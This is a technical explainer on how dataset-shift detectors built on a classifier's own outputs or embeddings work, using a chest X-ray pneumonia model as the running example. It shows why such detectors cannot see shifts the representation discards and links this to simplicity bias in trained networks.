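# Blind spots of shift detectors that reuse the monitored model's own representations

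## How does a shift detector built on a model's own outputs work?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train and validate a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. A shift detector is a program that looks for this difference, usually without the correct answers for the new data. Many shift detectors compare the deployed model's class probabilities, or the internal vectors from which it derives them, instead of comparing the data directly. A detector of this kind is an own-representation detector, and it depends on the same model it monitors (the monitored model).

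Much of the literature comes from medical imaging, so a chest X-ray classifier will serve as the running example. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia predictor in August, on data in which 0.1 percent of patients have the disease. For several months the model predicts pneumonia in about 0.1 percent of patients. In January it predicts pneumonia in 5 percent. The model has not changed, so the X-rays must have. The clinic cannot simply check whether the model is still accurate, because that takes labels. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, note that a diagnosis may follow an image by days, weeks or months, and that paying people to label images is often not feasible. A detector that needs only the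 images can at least help the clinic decide when a proper check is worth paying for.

### What can shift

X is the input (an X-ray) and Y is its label (pneumonia or not). P is the distribution of the data at validation time, and Q is the distribution in deployment. The input distribution P(X) describes how often each kind of X-ray appears. The classifier is meant to approximate P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image. The standard kinds of shift differ in which part of the joint distribution of X and Y stays fixed.

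In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking input to label does not, so Q(X) ≠ P(X) while Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X). For example, the hospital might start to admit more women or buy a new scanner. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as the common causes in medical imaging. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, prefer to call scanner changes "acquisition shift", since the patients' anatomy is the same and only the recording of it differs. The distinction is reasonable because a scanner with poor resolution can blur away the signs of disease, which changes Q(Y|X) as well. But most work on detection calls both population and scanner changes covariate shift.

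The January outbreak causes label shift. More patients have pneumonia (Q(Y) ≠ P(Y)), but a lung with pneumonia looks the same as before (Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y)). Medical authors often call this prevalence shift. Since sick lungs now make up more of the images, the input distribution changes too, and so does the probability that a given image indicates pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with a patient's cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month and stronger evidence in an epidemic. They suspect for the same reason that the August classifier, trained when pneumonia was rarer, would underestimate the number of cases in January.

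Concept drift is a change in the rule relating inputs to labels, so that Q(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X). For instance, the hospital adopts a new grading policy, and its radiologists now call pneumonia what they used to call normal. Label shift also alters P(Y|X), as the cough example shows, but researchers usually reserve the name concept drift for cases like the new policy. If the X-rays stay the same while the policy changes, no detector that works without labels can register the change. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, leave concept shift out of their study because detecting it requires labels. An unlabelled detector can therefore test only one hypothesis, that Q(X) = P(X).

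### Two-sample tests, false alarms and power

The clinic has no access to P(X) or Q(X), only to a sample of X-rays from each, and two samples always differ a little even when they come from the same source. A two-sample test decides whether they differ by more than chance would explain. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) calls the hypothesis that both samples come from one distribution the null hypothesis. Rejecting it when it is true is a Type I error, which in monitoring is a false alarm. Accepting it when the distributions differ is a Type II error, or a missed shift. The level of the test, α, is an upper bound on the probability of a false alarm, and engineers set it in advance, commonly at 0.05. Power is the probability that the test reports a shift when there is one, which equals one minus the probability of a Type II error.

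At a significance level of 0.05, a clinic that tests once a week should expect two or three false alarms a year from chance alone.

A test's power depends on the size of the shift, the number of images and what the test measures about each image. Kore and colleagues tried different sample sizes while adding X-rays of men to the new batch. With samples of 500 X-rays, their detector never came close to raising an alarm, even when the added X-rays made up half the batch. With 4,000, it raised an alarm once the added X-rays made up 40 percent. A small hospital can take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

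### From a pile of X-rays to an alarm

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives a slightly simplified description of most detectors, in which they shrink each input to a few numbers and then run a two-sample test on those numbers.

The engineers first set aside a reference set, a sample of images typical of the data on which they validated the model. It should not overlap with the training data. Alibi Detect's *Background*, the introductory page of an open-source library of drift detectors, explains that if part of the pipeline has been fitted to the reference images, they will differ from any new images and the detector will be too sensitive. Next, the engineers collect a new batch. For example, to study the months around the arrival of COVID-19, Kore and colleagues sampled 500 X-rays from one 30-day period and 500 from another that began 30 days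 after the first ended.

A function then turns each image x into a short vector z, its representation. A greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 40,000 numbers, far too many for most tests to handle well. The classifier that Kore and colleagues monitored reduces an X-ray to 14 numbers, one for each finding it predicts. The detector compares the two sets of vectors by computing a test statistic, a single number that tends to be large when the sets differ. It then calculates the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if there had been no shift, and raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below α.

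A shift detector can use any of several representations from a classifier, each computed from the one before. The last hidden layer produces an embedding, often several hundred or a thousand numbers long. The classification layer turns the embedding into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities that add up to one, and the largest probability gives the predicted class. Lipton and colleagues introduced the test on a classifier's outputs as black-box shift detection (BBSD), "black box" because it doesn't require knowing how the classifier computes them. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) distinguished a version that uses softmax probabilities (BBSDs) from one that uses predicted classes (BBSDh), and matched a statistical test to each.

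For softmax vectors the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, run on one class at a time. Take the probability of pneumonia that the model assigns to each X-ray. For any value t, let F(t) be the share of reference images with a probability of t or less, and G(t) the same share in the new batch. The statistic is the widest gap between the two curves:

Z = max over t of |F(t) − G(t)|

Suppose 90 percent of the reference X-rays get a pneumonia probability below 0.2, but only 82 percent of the new ones do. If no other cutoff gives a larger gap, then Z = 0.08.

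With K classes there are K such tests, and each can raise a false alarm. To compensate, the Bonferroni correction reports a shift only if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K, which is 0.005 for ten classes and α = 0.05. For the two-class pneumonia model, the threshold is 0.025. With 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones, Z must then exceed about 0.074 by the usual large-sample approximation, so the gap of 0.08 counts as a shift. With only 100 new images, Z would have to exceed 0.15, and the same gap would not count as a shift.

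The correction limits false alarms but is stricter than necessary. In a two-class model the probabilities of "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" add up to one, so the second test repeats the first. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt show that the real false-alarm rate is then at most α/2, with a corresponding loss of power. They instead split the reference data at random 100 times, test each pair of halves, and use as the cut-off the p-value that only 5 percent of these no-shift comparisons fall below. According to Alibi Detect, testing class by class also misses shifts in which each probability keeps its own distribution and only the way they vary together changes.

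Predicted classes call for a chi-squared test, which compares counts. Rabanser and colleagues put the counts in a table with one row for the reference set, one for the new batch, and a column per class. If O is the count in a cell and E the count one would expect if both rows had the same class proportions (row total times column total, divided by the grand total), the statistic is

X² = sum over all cells of (O − E)² / E

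and with C classes it follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom when there is no shift. Put in figures like those of the January outbreak: 2 positives among 2,000 reference X-rays, 25 among 500 new ones. With equal proportions one would expect 21.6 and 5.4. X² comes to about 90, where 3.84 would suffice for an alarm at the 0.05 level. The test is simple and cheap, but it disregards confidence. If every pneumonia probability of 0.9 fell to 0.6, the predicted classes would be the same and X² would be zero.

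Embeddings are too long for class-by-class treatment to be attractive, and for these the standard tool is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of Gretton and colleagues. In its general form MMD is the largest difference between the two samples' averages that any function from a chosen family can produce. With a suitable family this reduces to comparing pairs of points by means of a kernel, a measure of similarity. Rabanser and colleagues use

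κ(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical vectors and drops towards 0 as they move apart; σ is the median distance between points in the pooled sample. The estimate of squared MMD is then the average similarity between pairs within the reference set, plus the average similarity between pairs within the new batch, minus twice the average similarity between pairs with one member from each. If the two sets occupy the same region, the terms cancel. If the new vectors lie somewhere else, cross-pairs are less alike than the others and the result is positive.

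Which differences the test can detect depends on the kernel. Gretton and colleagues mention that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance, however different their tails. With a Gaussian kernel like the one above, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This guarantee applies to the distributions of z, the vectors that go into the test.

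To get a p-value for MMD, engineers shuffle. If there has been no shift, the tags "reference" and "new" are arbitrary, and redistributing them at random should make no systematic difference. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, took 200 reference images and 200 new ones, pooled the 400, dealt them at random into two groups of 200, and recomputed a fast approximation of MMD. They did this 999 times for each test. If b of the shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, then

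p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999)

so that 12 such shuffles would mean p = 0.013, and no result can be smaller than 0.001. As a check they ran the procedure on pairs of samples without any shift, and one or two pairs in every 30 set off an alarm, about what a level of 0.05 implies. The shuffling has to respect the structure of the data, though. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, had mammograms that came four to an examination, and they shuffled whole examinations, because scattering images of one patient across both groups would have inflated the false-alarm rate.

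### Scores for a single image

All these tests are batch detectors, which compare one set of inputs with another. A related task, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, scores one input at a time and flags those that look unlike the training data. The two tasks can give different results. A batch with too many women in it has shifted even if every X-ray in it is ordinary, while one photograph of a knee among 500 chest X-rays is plainly out of place but hardly changes the batch. OOD scores are still relevant here because they mostly use the same softmax outputs and embeddings. Four of these scores come up repeatedly.

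The maximum softmax probability, max over c of p(c|x), is the model's confidence in its most likely class. The detector treats an input as suspect when this value is low.

The energy score instead uses the logits f(c, x) and is defined as E(x) = −log Σ exp f(c, x), where the sum runs over the classes c. A high value marks the input as suspect. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax output, so the two scores can disagree.

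The Mahalanobis distance uses the embedding z. Engineers compute the mean embedding μ(c) of each class in the training data and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. They then score the input by its distance to the nearest class, min over c of (z − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ(c)). The Σ⁻¹ term gives more weight to displacements in directions where training embeddings vary little.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to its k-th closest training embedding, where the engineers choose k. It doesn't use class means.

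A score for single inputs can also be used to detect shift in a batch, by comparing its distribution over the batch with its distribution over the reference set. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods for medical systems, treats maximum softmax probability, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the classes) as quantities to track over time in this way. Alibi Detect includes a detector that computes the entropy of each prediction and runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on these entropies.

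### Which representation to test

None of the statistics requires z to come from the monitored model. A kernel test, for example, works on vectors from any source. A hospital that wants to monitor its X-rays for shift has broadly three options.

A shift detector can use the monitored model's own softmax outputs or embeddings, or it can use an independent encoder, a network trained for another purpose. Roschewitz and colleagues, for example, tried encoders trained on unlabeled images, some on everyday photographs and some on medical scans. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes a chest X-ray monitor that takes 1,024-number embeddings from MedImageInsight, a large general-purpose network for medical images, and measures how far their distribution has moved.

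The hospital can also use a representation closer to the raw input. The simplest option is to test the pixels, usually after some compression. Badea and colleagues averaged each X-ray down to a 14 by 14 grid and projected the result to 64 numbers. A more complex option is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. Kore and colleagues used one with a 512-number vector. Autoencoders need upkeep, and the chest X-ray monitor in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* began with one but moved to MedImageInsight, partly to avoid retraining an encoder at every site.

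Engineers can also train a new classifier to distinguish reference inputs from new ones, using any representation, and conclude that there is a shift if the classifier does better than chance. Roschewitz and colleagues rule out this domain classifier as impractical for continuous monitoring because they would have to train a new one for every batch.

### Why engineers reuse the monitored model

The most obvious reason to reuse a model's outputs is that it takes little extra work. The model has to process every X-ray anyway, so its outputs are already available. Badea and colleagues found that, once the network had run, the extra computation for a window of 200 images took between 0.02 and about 6 milliseconds, depending on the signal. There is also no second network to train, license or maintain. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a classifier built years ago, without monitoring in mind,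 can be turned into a shift detector.

The statistical reason for testing a model's outputs is that they have few dimensions, and two-sample tests lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Lipton and colleagues say the main advantage of testing a classifier's predictions is that one need only compare one-dimensional distributions. When they removed half the examples of one digit from a set of handwritten digits, the test on the classifier's output had more power than a kernel test on the images, and it improved as they trained the classifier further. For label shift, they also proved that, under mild conditions, a change in the class frequencies always changes the distribution of predictions. Rabanser and colleagues later found that softmax outputs were the best representation overall across a much wider range of simulated shifts, which the method was not designed for.

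The last reason is relevance. Input data change constantly, and most changes are harmless. A test on raw pixels may raise an alarm over a new image border or a slightly different exposure, and a hospital that receives such alarms every week will stop reading them. The monitored model's outputs respond only to changes that affect its predictions, which are presumably the changes its owners care about. Alibi Detect recommends its uncertainty-based detectors because they directly target drift that is likely to affect the model's performance.

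This argument assumes that whatever the model doesn't respond to is irrelevant to the task. But a pneumonia classifier learns from a finite set of X-rays, and it may have learned to use one sign of the disease and not another that is just as informative, or more informative in next year's patients. If that second sign becomes more or less common, the softmax outputs may not change at all, and a detector that relies only on those outputs would then miss the shift.

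## Why can no statistical test recover a change that the representation has removed?

Let φ be the function that turns an X-ray X into its representation Z = φ(X). The shift detector receives only two lists of Z values, one from the reference set and one from the new batch. If a sign of pneumonia that the classifier ignores becomes rarer but the distribution of Z stays the same, the new list is statistically indistinguishable from one from an unshifted batch. The detector therefore raises alarms at the same rate as when nothing has changed. Its power to detect this shift equals its false-alarm rate, so a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will report the shift 5 percent of the time.

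The choice of test makes no difference, because the argument assumes only that the test works from Z. It applies to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to MMD with any kernel, even a Gaussian one, and to a domain classifier trained on Z. A larger sample doesn't help, since a million new X-rays only add a million values of Z from the same distribution.

Lipton and colleagues prove that if the distribution of inputs is unchanged, so is the distribution of predictions. A real difference in predictions therefore proves a difference in inputs. They add that the converse is false. An unchanged distribution of predictions shows only that the same share of inputs falls in each region that the classifier maps to a given class, and the inputs within a region can change completely. A classifier that labels 5 percent of X-rays positive in both August and January may be flagging quite different images in the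 two months.

Rabanser and colleagues also concede that it is "trivial to construct" shifts that leave the representation's distribution fixed, because a map from many dimensions to few sends many inputs to the same output. They speculate that such shifts may be exceedingly unlikely unless an adversary designs them, and they defend their method by its experimental results. Their guess seems fair for a random projection, which is chosen independently of the shift. It seems less plausible for a trained classifier, because training selects which features to keep.

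### An example with two bits

Suppose each X-ray contains only two bits, C and S. C is a core feature, such as an opacity in the lung, and always equals the label, where 1 means pneumonia. S is a shortcut feature, such as a marker that portable scanners leave in the corner of the image. Half of the patients have pneumonia, and half of the images have the marker. In the training data, C and S agree in 95 percent of cases because the hospital uses portable scanners mostly for its sickest patients. The model has learned to output S, as networks sometimes do when a shortcut is easier to learn.

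The hospital then buys more portable scanners and uses them more widely. Half of the patients still have pneumonia and half of the images still have the marker, but the two bits now agree in only 60 percent of cases.

| C (pneumonia) | S (marker) | Share in training | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.20 |

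The model is right exactly when the bits agree, so its accuracy falls from 95 percent in training to 60 percent in deployment. Its output is 1 in half of the cases in both settings (0.475 + 0.025 in training, 0.30 + 0.20 in deployment), so a detector that works from the outputs cannot detect the change.

A detector that uses both bits needs very little data. For example, it could count the disagreements between C and S in 20 new X-rays and raise an alarm if there are four or more. On average, it would find one disagreement without the shift and eight after it. By the binomial distribution, it would raise a false alarm 1.6 percent of the time and detect the shift 98.4 percent of the time.

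The detector has to test C and S together, because the shift changes only the relation between them. Each bit equals 1 in half of the cases before and after the shift. If the detector tested the bits one at a time, as the class-by-class Kolmogorov–Smirnov procedure does with softmax probabilities, every test would again have power equal to its false-alarm rate. A test such as MMD on the pair (C, S) can detect the change.

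Labels would also solve the problem. Since C equals the label, C and S disagree exactly when the prediction is wrong. A test that had a radiologist label 20 X-rays and flagged a shift if at least four predictions were wrong would have the same error rates.

### The bound on power

A representation usually weakens a shift without removing it entirely, so a bound that also covers partial removal is useful. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the outcomes' probabilities. The probability in each of the table's four rows changes by 0.175, so the TV between the training and deployment inputs is half of 0.70, or 0.35. The TV between the two distributions of model outputs is zero.

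An alarm is also an event. Let A be the set of samples that make the detector raise one. The probability of A without a shift is at most α, and its probability after the shift is the power. These two probabilities can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of samples, so

power ≤ α + TV(P_Zⁿ, Q_Zⁿ)

where P_Zⁿ is the distribution of n independent values of Z without a shift and Q_Zⁿ is their distribution after it. If Z has the same distribution in both cases, the last term is zero and the power is at most α. Enlarging the reference set doesn't loosen the bound, because the reference images come from P whether or not a shift has occurred.

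There is always a test whose power exceeds its false-alarm rate by the full total variation distance, so the limit is tight. For 20 pairs of bits, that test is the one above with its cut-off at four disagreements. The distance between samples of 20 is therefore 0.984 − 0.016 = 0.968, compared with 0.35 for a single X-ray.

The distance for n inputs is at most n times the distance for one. For example, if the distributions of Z for a single X-ray are 0.0001 apart, then for a batch of 500 they are at most 0.05 apart, and a test at the 0.05 level can't have more than 10 percent power. Any distance above zero grows towards 1 as images are added, so a suitable test could eventually detect the shift, but a distance of zero stays at zero however many images there are.

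The data-processing inequality explains why the distance for Z can't exceed the distance for X. Any statement about Z is also a statement about X. "Z lies in the set B" means the same as "X is one of the inputs that φ maps into B". The largest difference over all events that involve Z is thus a maximum over a subset of the events that involve X, and

TV(P_Z, Q_Z) ≤ TV(P_X, Q_X).

The inequality also holds when φ adds random noise, and for other common measures of the distance between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the two-bit example, φ keeps S and drops C, so the distance falls from 0.35 to 0.

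### From the input to the predicted class

A classifier applies several such functions in a row, and the inequality holds at each step:

TV(input) ≥ TV(embedding) ≥ TV(logits) ≥ TV(softmax) ≥ TV(predicted class)

Each step may discard different information. If the classification layer multiplies an embedding of 1,024 numbers by a weight matrix to produce 14 logits, the embedding can move in at least 1,010 independent directions without changing the logits. The softmax function discards any constant added to all the logits, and choosing the most likely class discards the confidence. Engineers who suspect that the softmax vector discards too much can test the embedding instead, but this helps only if the hidden layers have kept the relevant feature.

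In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared two ways to estimate how common each class has become in unlabelled data. Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton and colleagues introduced alongside their test, uses a table of predicted against true classes. The other method fits the class frequencies to the model's full probability vectors by maximum likelihood. With well-calibrated probabilities, the second method's mean squared error could be 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. Garg, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to information that the table discards.

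The chain of inequalities concerns the best possible test at each stage, and a kernel test on raw images can be far from the best. The inequalities are therefore consistent with the handwritten-digit experiment of Lipton and colleagues, in which testing the classifier's output worked better than testing the images. Garg and colleagues describe the same trade-off in estimation, where one could in principle work with the inputs directly, but a well-chosen Z makes the problem easier to solve from a finite sample. A good representation improves power against the shifts it preserves but leaves the detector with no power against the shifts it removes.

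The same limit applies to detectors that monitor a continuous stream of data. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) proposes a detector on embeddings for users who know little about the likely type of shift or want to detect any shift. One version finds the point in the stream where the average embedding changes most, adjusting for the number of inputs on each side, and then fits a logistic regression to distinguish the inputs before that point from those after it. It can detect only shifts that alter the distribution of the embeddings. If that distribution stays the same, the detector gains no evidence, however long it runs. This is true of every encoder, including one trained independently of the monitored model, although a different encoder will usually miss different shifts.

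### Features that the model encodes weakly

A real network may keep a faint trace of C. Whether a test can use that trace depends on its size relative to the other variation in Z.

Take a single number from the representation and let d be its standardized mean difference, the change in its average divided by its standard deviation. With n images in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/n) standard deviations. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To reach that 80 percent of the time, the true difference must be about 2.80 standard errors. Setting d = 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

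n ≈ 15.7 / d²

images per group. If d = 1, about 16 images are enough. If the representation weakens the feature twentyfold, so that d = 0.05, the test needs about 6,300. The required sample grows with the square of the weakening, and a factor of 20 becomes a factor of 400.

A clinic that compares batches of 500 X-rays would detect a shift of d = 0.05 only about 12 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In practice, this detector would be hard to distinguish from one with no information about the feature.

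The formula also underestimates the number of images needed if the engineers don't know which number in the embedding to test. Suppose they test all 1,024 numbers with the Bonferroni correction, and only one carries the feature. They would need about 48/d² images per group, or roughly 19,000 at d = 0.05, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift in that number.

This also answers the objection that, in the two-bit example, the marker is unlikely to remain in exactly half of the images. Suppose its share rises from 50 to 52 percent as the hospital spreads its scanners around. The outputs have now shifted, but d is only 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and a test on the outputs would need about 9,800 X-rays per group. The test that uses both bits would still need about 20 new X-rays. If the marker's share rose to 70 percent, the detector would do much better, but it would be responding to how common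 the marker was and not to the weaker connection with pneumonia that makes the model unreliable.

A better test can detect some weakly encoded changes. Suppose the model still outputs S as its predicted class, with a probability of 0.99 when C agrees and 0.98 when C disagrees. If nothing else affects the probabilities, one can identify every disagreement from the softmax vector. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect the change with a few hundred images, because its statistic depends only on the order of the values. A test based on ordinary distances could easily miss it, because 0.98 and 0.99 are so close.

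Now suppose that differences in exposure and posture move the probabilities by much more than 0.01. The trace of C is then mixed with unrelated variation, and rescaling the numbers enlarges both. A better kernel, or weights that emphasise the right direction, can recover a small signal when there is little other variation. When the other variation is much larger than the signal, even the best test needs many more images. If the representation has removed the signal completely, no number of images is enough.

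### What black-box shift detection guarantees

Black-box shift detection has a guarantee against missing one kind of change. Lipton and colleagues proved that, under three assumptions, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the distribution of predicted classes has changed. First, the change must be a label shift, so that images of each class look the same as before. Second, every class that occurs in deployment must also occur in the reference data. Third, the classifier's confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each combination of predicted and true class, must be invertible. For a two-class model, the matrix is invertible if the model predicts pneumonia at different rates for sick and healthy patients.

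The proof takes three steps. The prediction ŷ depends on the true label y only through the image. If the images within each class keep their distribution, the predictions within each class must do so too:

q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y)

where p refers to the reference data and q to deployment. The overall share of each prediction is then a weighted average of these fixed rates, with the new class frequencies as weights:

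q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y), summed over the classes y.

An invertible confusion matrix ensures that different class frequencies on the right always produce different predictions on the left.

The two-bit model satisfies the condition on the confusion matrix. In training, it predicts pneumonia for 95 percent of patients who have it and 5 percent of those who don't. If the share of patients with pneumonia is π and nothing else has changed, the share of positive predictions will be 0.05 + 0.90π. An outbreak that raises π from 50 to 70 percent therefore raises the share of positive predictions from 50 to 68 percent. The detector catches this change even though the model relies entirely on a marker in the corner.

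The new scanners invalidate the first step of the proof. Fewer of the sick and more of the healthy now have the marker, so the model predicts pneumonia for 60 percent of the sick and 40 percent of the healthy. This changes the rates p(ŷ | y), which the rest of the proof assumes are fixed. Half of the predictions are still positive, so the formula still gives π = 50 percent. This happens to be the correct share of patients with pneumonia, but it does not reveal that the model's accuracy has fallen by 35 percentage points.

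Without the first step, a change in the class frequencies can go unnoticed. Suppose pneumonia rises to 70 percent of patients, while the model's positive rate falls to 60 percent among the sick and rises to about 27 percent among the healthy. The share of positive predictions is then 0.42 + 0.08, or 50 percent, the same as before.

The confusion matrix is not always invertible either. Suppose a classifier has separate classes for bacterial and viral pneumonia but cannot distinguish them. If viral cases replaced bacterial ones, the predictions would stay the same, even though this is a pure label shift. Lipton and colleagues treat the matrix's smallest singular value, a measure of how close it is to being non-invertible, as a guide to the quality of the classifier. Their bound on the squared error of the estimated class frequencies grows in proportion to one over the square of this value.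 As with d, halving the singular value roughly quadruples the number of images needed for the same bound. In their handwritten-digit experiment, both the singular value and the power of the test rose between the first and fifth epochs (passes through the training data).

Garg and colleagues extend the argument beyond predicted classes. Under label shift, any function of the image, including one with random noise, keeps its distribution within each class. One can then recover the class frequencies from Z if the within-class distributions of Z are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This result applies to softmax vectors and embeddings. It also helps explain why own-representation detectors do well on label shift in particular, since a classifier learns to preserve the differences between classes.

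Later methods improve the estimates but keep much the same assumptions. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) still requires that the distribution of images within each class stay the same and that the confusion matrix be invertible or have full column rank. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) derives a linear-independence condition under which the matrix is invertible.

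Lipton and colleagues claim their theorem only for label shift. They say the test can "sometimes" detect covariate shift and concept drift, and call this a surprising byproduct. They also warn that the label shift assumption fails when an unobserved variable affects both the image and the label. In the example, the severity of a patient's illness may be such a variable, since it affects both the diagnosis and the choice of scanner.

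They suggest checking the assumption by estimating the new class frequencies, reweighting the labelled reference images to match, and comparing them with the new images through a kernel on some feature map. If the two sets differ by more than sampling error, something other than the class frequencies has changed. But this check also depends on a representation. In the two-bit example, the reweighted reference data would match the deployment data perfectly if the feature map were S alone, whereas a feature map with both C and S would reveal the mismatch.

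### How this differs from concept drift

An undetected fall in accuracy can come from a change that the representation has removed or from concept drift, which no detector without labels could have caught. The two problems may look alike, but they have different causes and remedies.

A new grading policy changes how X-rays are labelled but not the X-rays themselves. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that pure concept drift of this kind had exactly zero effect on every label-free metric in every time window of its evaluation. Detectors that don't use labels can still detect what *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls "mixture" drift, in which the inputs and the labelling rule change together.

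In the two-bit example, the inputs have changed but the labelling rule has not, since an opacity in the lung means pneumonia in both periods. This is covariate shift, and a detector with access to both bits can identify it without labels. Someone who can observe only S would see the same change as concept drift with unchanged inputs, because the marker is as common as before but now indicates pneumonia 60 percent of the time instead of 95.

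Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves a general version of this. A covariate shift may stop being one when some of the input information is dropped, and only sufficient representations, which retain everything the input reveals about the label, always preserve it. S is not sufficient, because C predicts the label better than S does. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) also gives a condition for a representation to preserve one particular covariate shift: among inputs with the same representation, the label must be independent of how much more or less common each input has become. The example violates this condition because, among images with the marker, those of healthy patients have become eight times as common and those of sick patients about a third less common.

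One can even measure how much of the shift the representation has hidden. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. It splits the total shift into two parts:

KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y | X)

KL(X) measures the change in the inputs, and KL(Y | X) measures the change in the rule that connects inputs to labels. Estimating KL(Y | X) requires labels from deployment. With both bits as the input, KL(X) is 0.6 × ln(0.30/0.475) + 0.4 × ln(0.20/0.025), or about 0.56, and KL(Y | X) is zero. With S alone as the input, KL(X) is zero and KL(Y | X) is about 0.56. The total is the same, but the representation has moved all of it into KL(Y | X), which a detector can't measure without labels.

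The hospital needs labels to detect a change in grading policy, but a representation that includes C would be enough to detect a change like the one in the example. The hospital can't determine from the model's outputs whether it has a problem of this second kind. If the model had learned to output C instead of S, half of its predictions would have been positive both before and after the new scanners arrived. The detector would again have raised no alarm, but the model would have been 100 percent accurate throughout.

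## Which input features do trained networks discard, and at which layer?

If one feature already predicts the pneumonia labels, a classifier gains little in training from learning a second. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks trained to recognise pneumonia that relied on a shortcut feature, the metal tokens that particular hospitals leave in their X-rays, rather than on signs of the disease. Whether an own-representation detector can register a change in the lungs depends on how much information about their appearance survives in the layer it tests.

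### A preference for simple features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses datasets in which several features predict the label but differ in simplicity. A feature is simple if a decision boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes using that feature alone. In one dataset, each image is a handwritten digit stacked with a colour photograph. The digit 0 always appears with a car and the digit 1 with a truck, so either half identifies the class. Four standard image classifiers trained on 50,000 of these images all reached 100 percent accuracy.

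Shah and colleagues then shuffled the photographs among the images, so that a zero was as likely to come with a truck as with a car. The distribution of the logits stayed essentially the same. When they shuffled the digits instead, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. The photographs were learnable, since one of the four architectures reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on them alone.

Shuffling the photographs changes only their pairing with the digits, so this is the same kind of shift as in the two-bit example, here with real networks. Shah and colleagues write that methods that detect shift from logits or softmax probabilities may fail because of this bias.

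Networks can prefer a simple feature even when it is less accurate than the complex ones. In a synthetic dataset, one coordinate predicted the label 95 percent of the time using one straight boundary, while the other coordinates predicted it perfectly but needed a boundary with six pieces. Small fully connected networks learned only the simple coordinate and reached about 95 percent test accuracy. When Shah and colleagues removed that coordinate, the same networks reached 100 percent. Combining several independently trained networks didn't help much, because together they still ignored every complex feature. A hospital that monitored several independently trained copies of its classifier could therefore have the same blind spot in all of them.

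Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues gave a general definition of simplicity bias, which the earlier work lacked. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm when one group of inputs is more complex for the model than another, even if the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

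### Ignored by the output, present in the embedding

The experiments with stacked images examine only the network's output. The photographs could have no effect on that output and still be represented in the network's embedding, where MMD could detect a change. Researchers usually check for this by decoding, which means they freeze the trained network, compute its embeddings for a set of images, and fit a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict the feature from those embeddings.

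Decoding accuracy gives a rough idea of how many images a shift detector would need. Suppose half of the X-rays show a feature, and X-rays with and without it form two bell curves of equal width along the embedding direction that best separates them. If a linear classifier recovers the feature with 94 percent accuracy, the centres of the curves are 3.1 standard deviations apart. A rise in the feature's frequency from 50 to 60 percent then gives a standardized mean difference d of about 0.17. By the formula n ≈ 15.7/d², a test along that direction needs about 560 images per group for 80 percent power. If the decoding accuracy is only 55 percent, the test needs about 25,000 per group.

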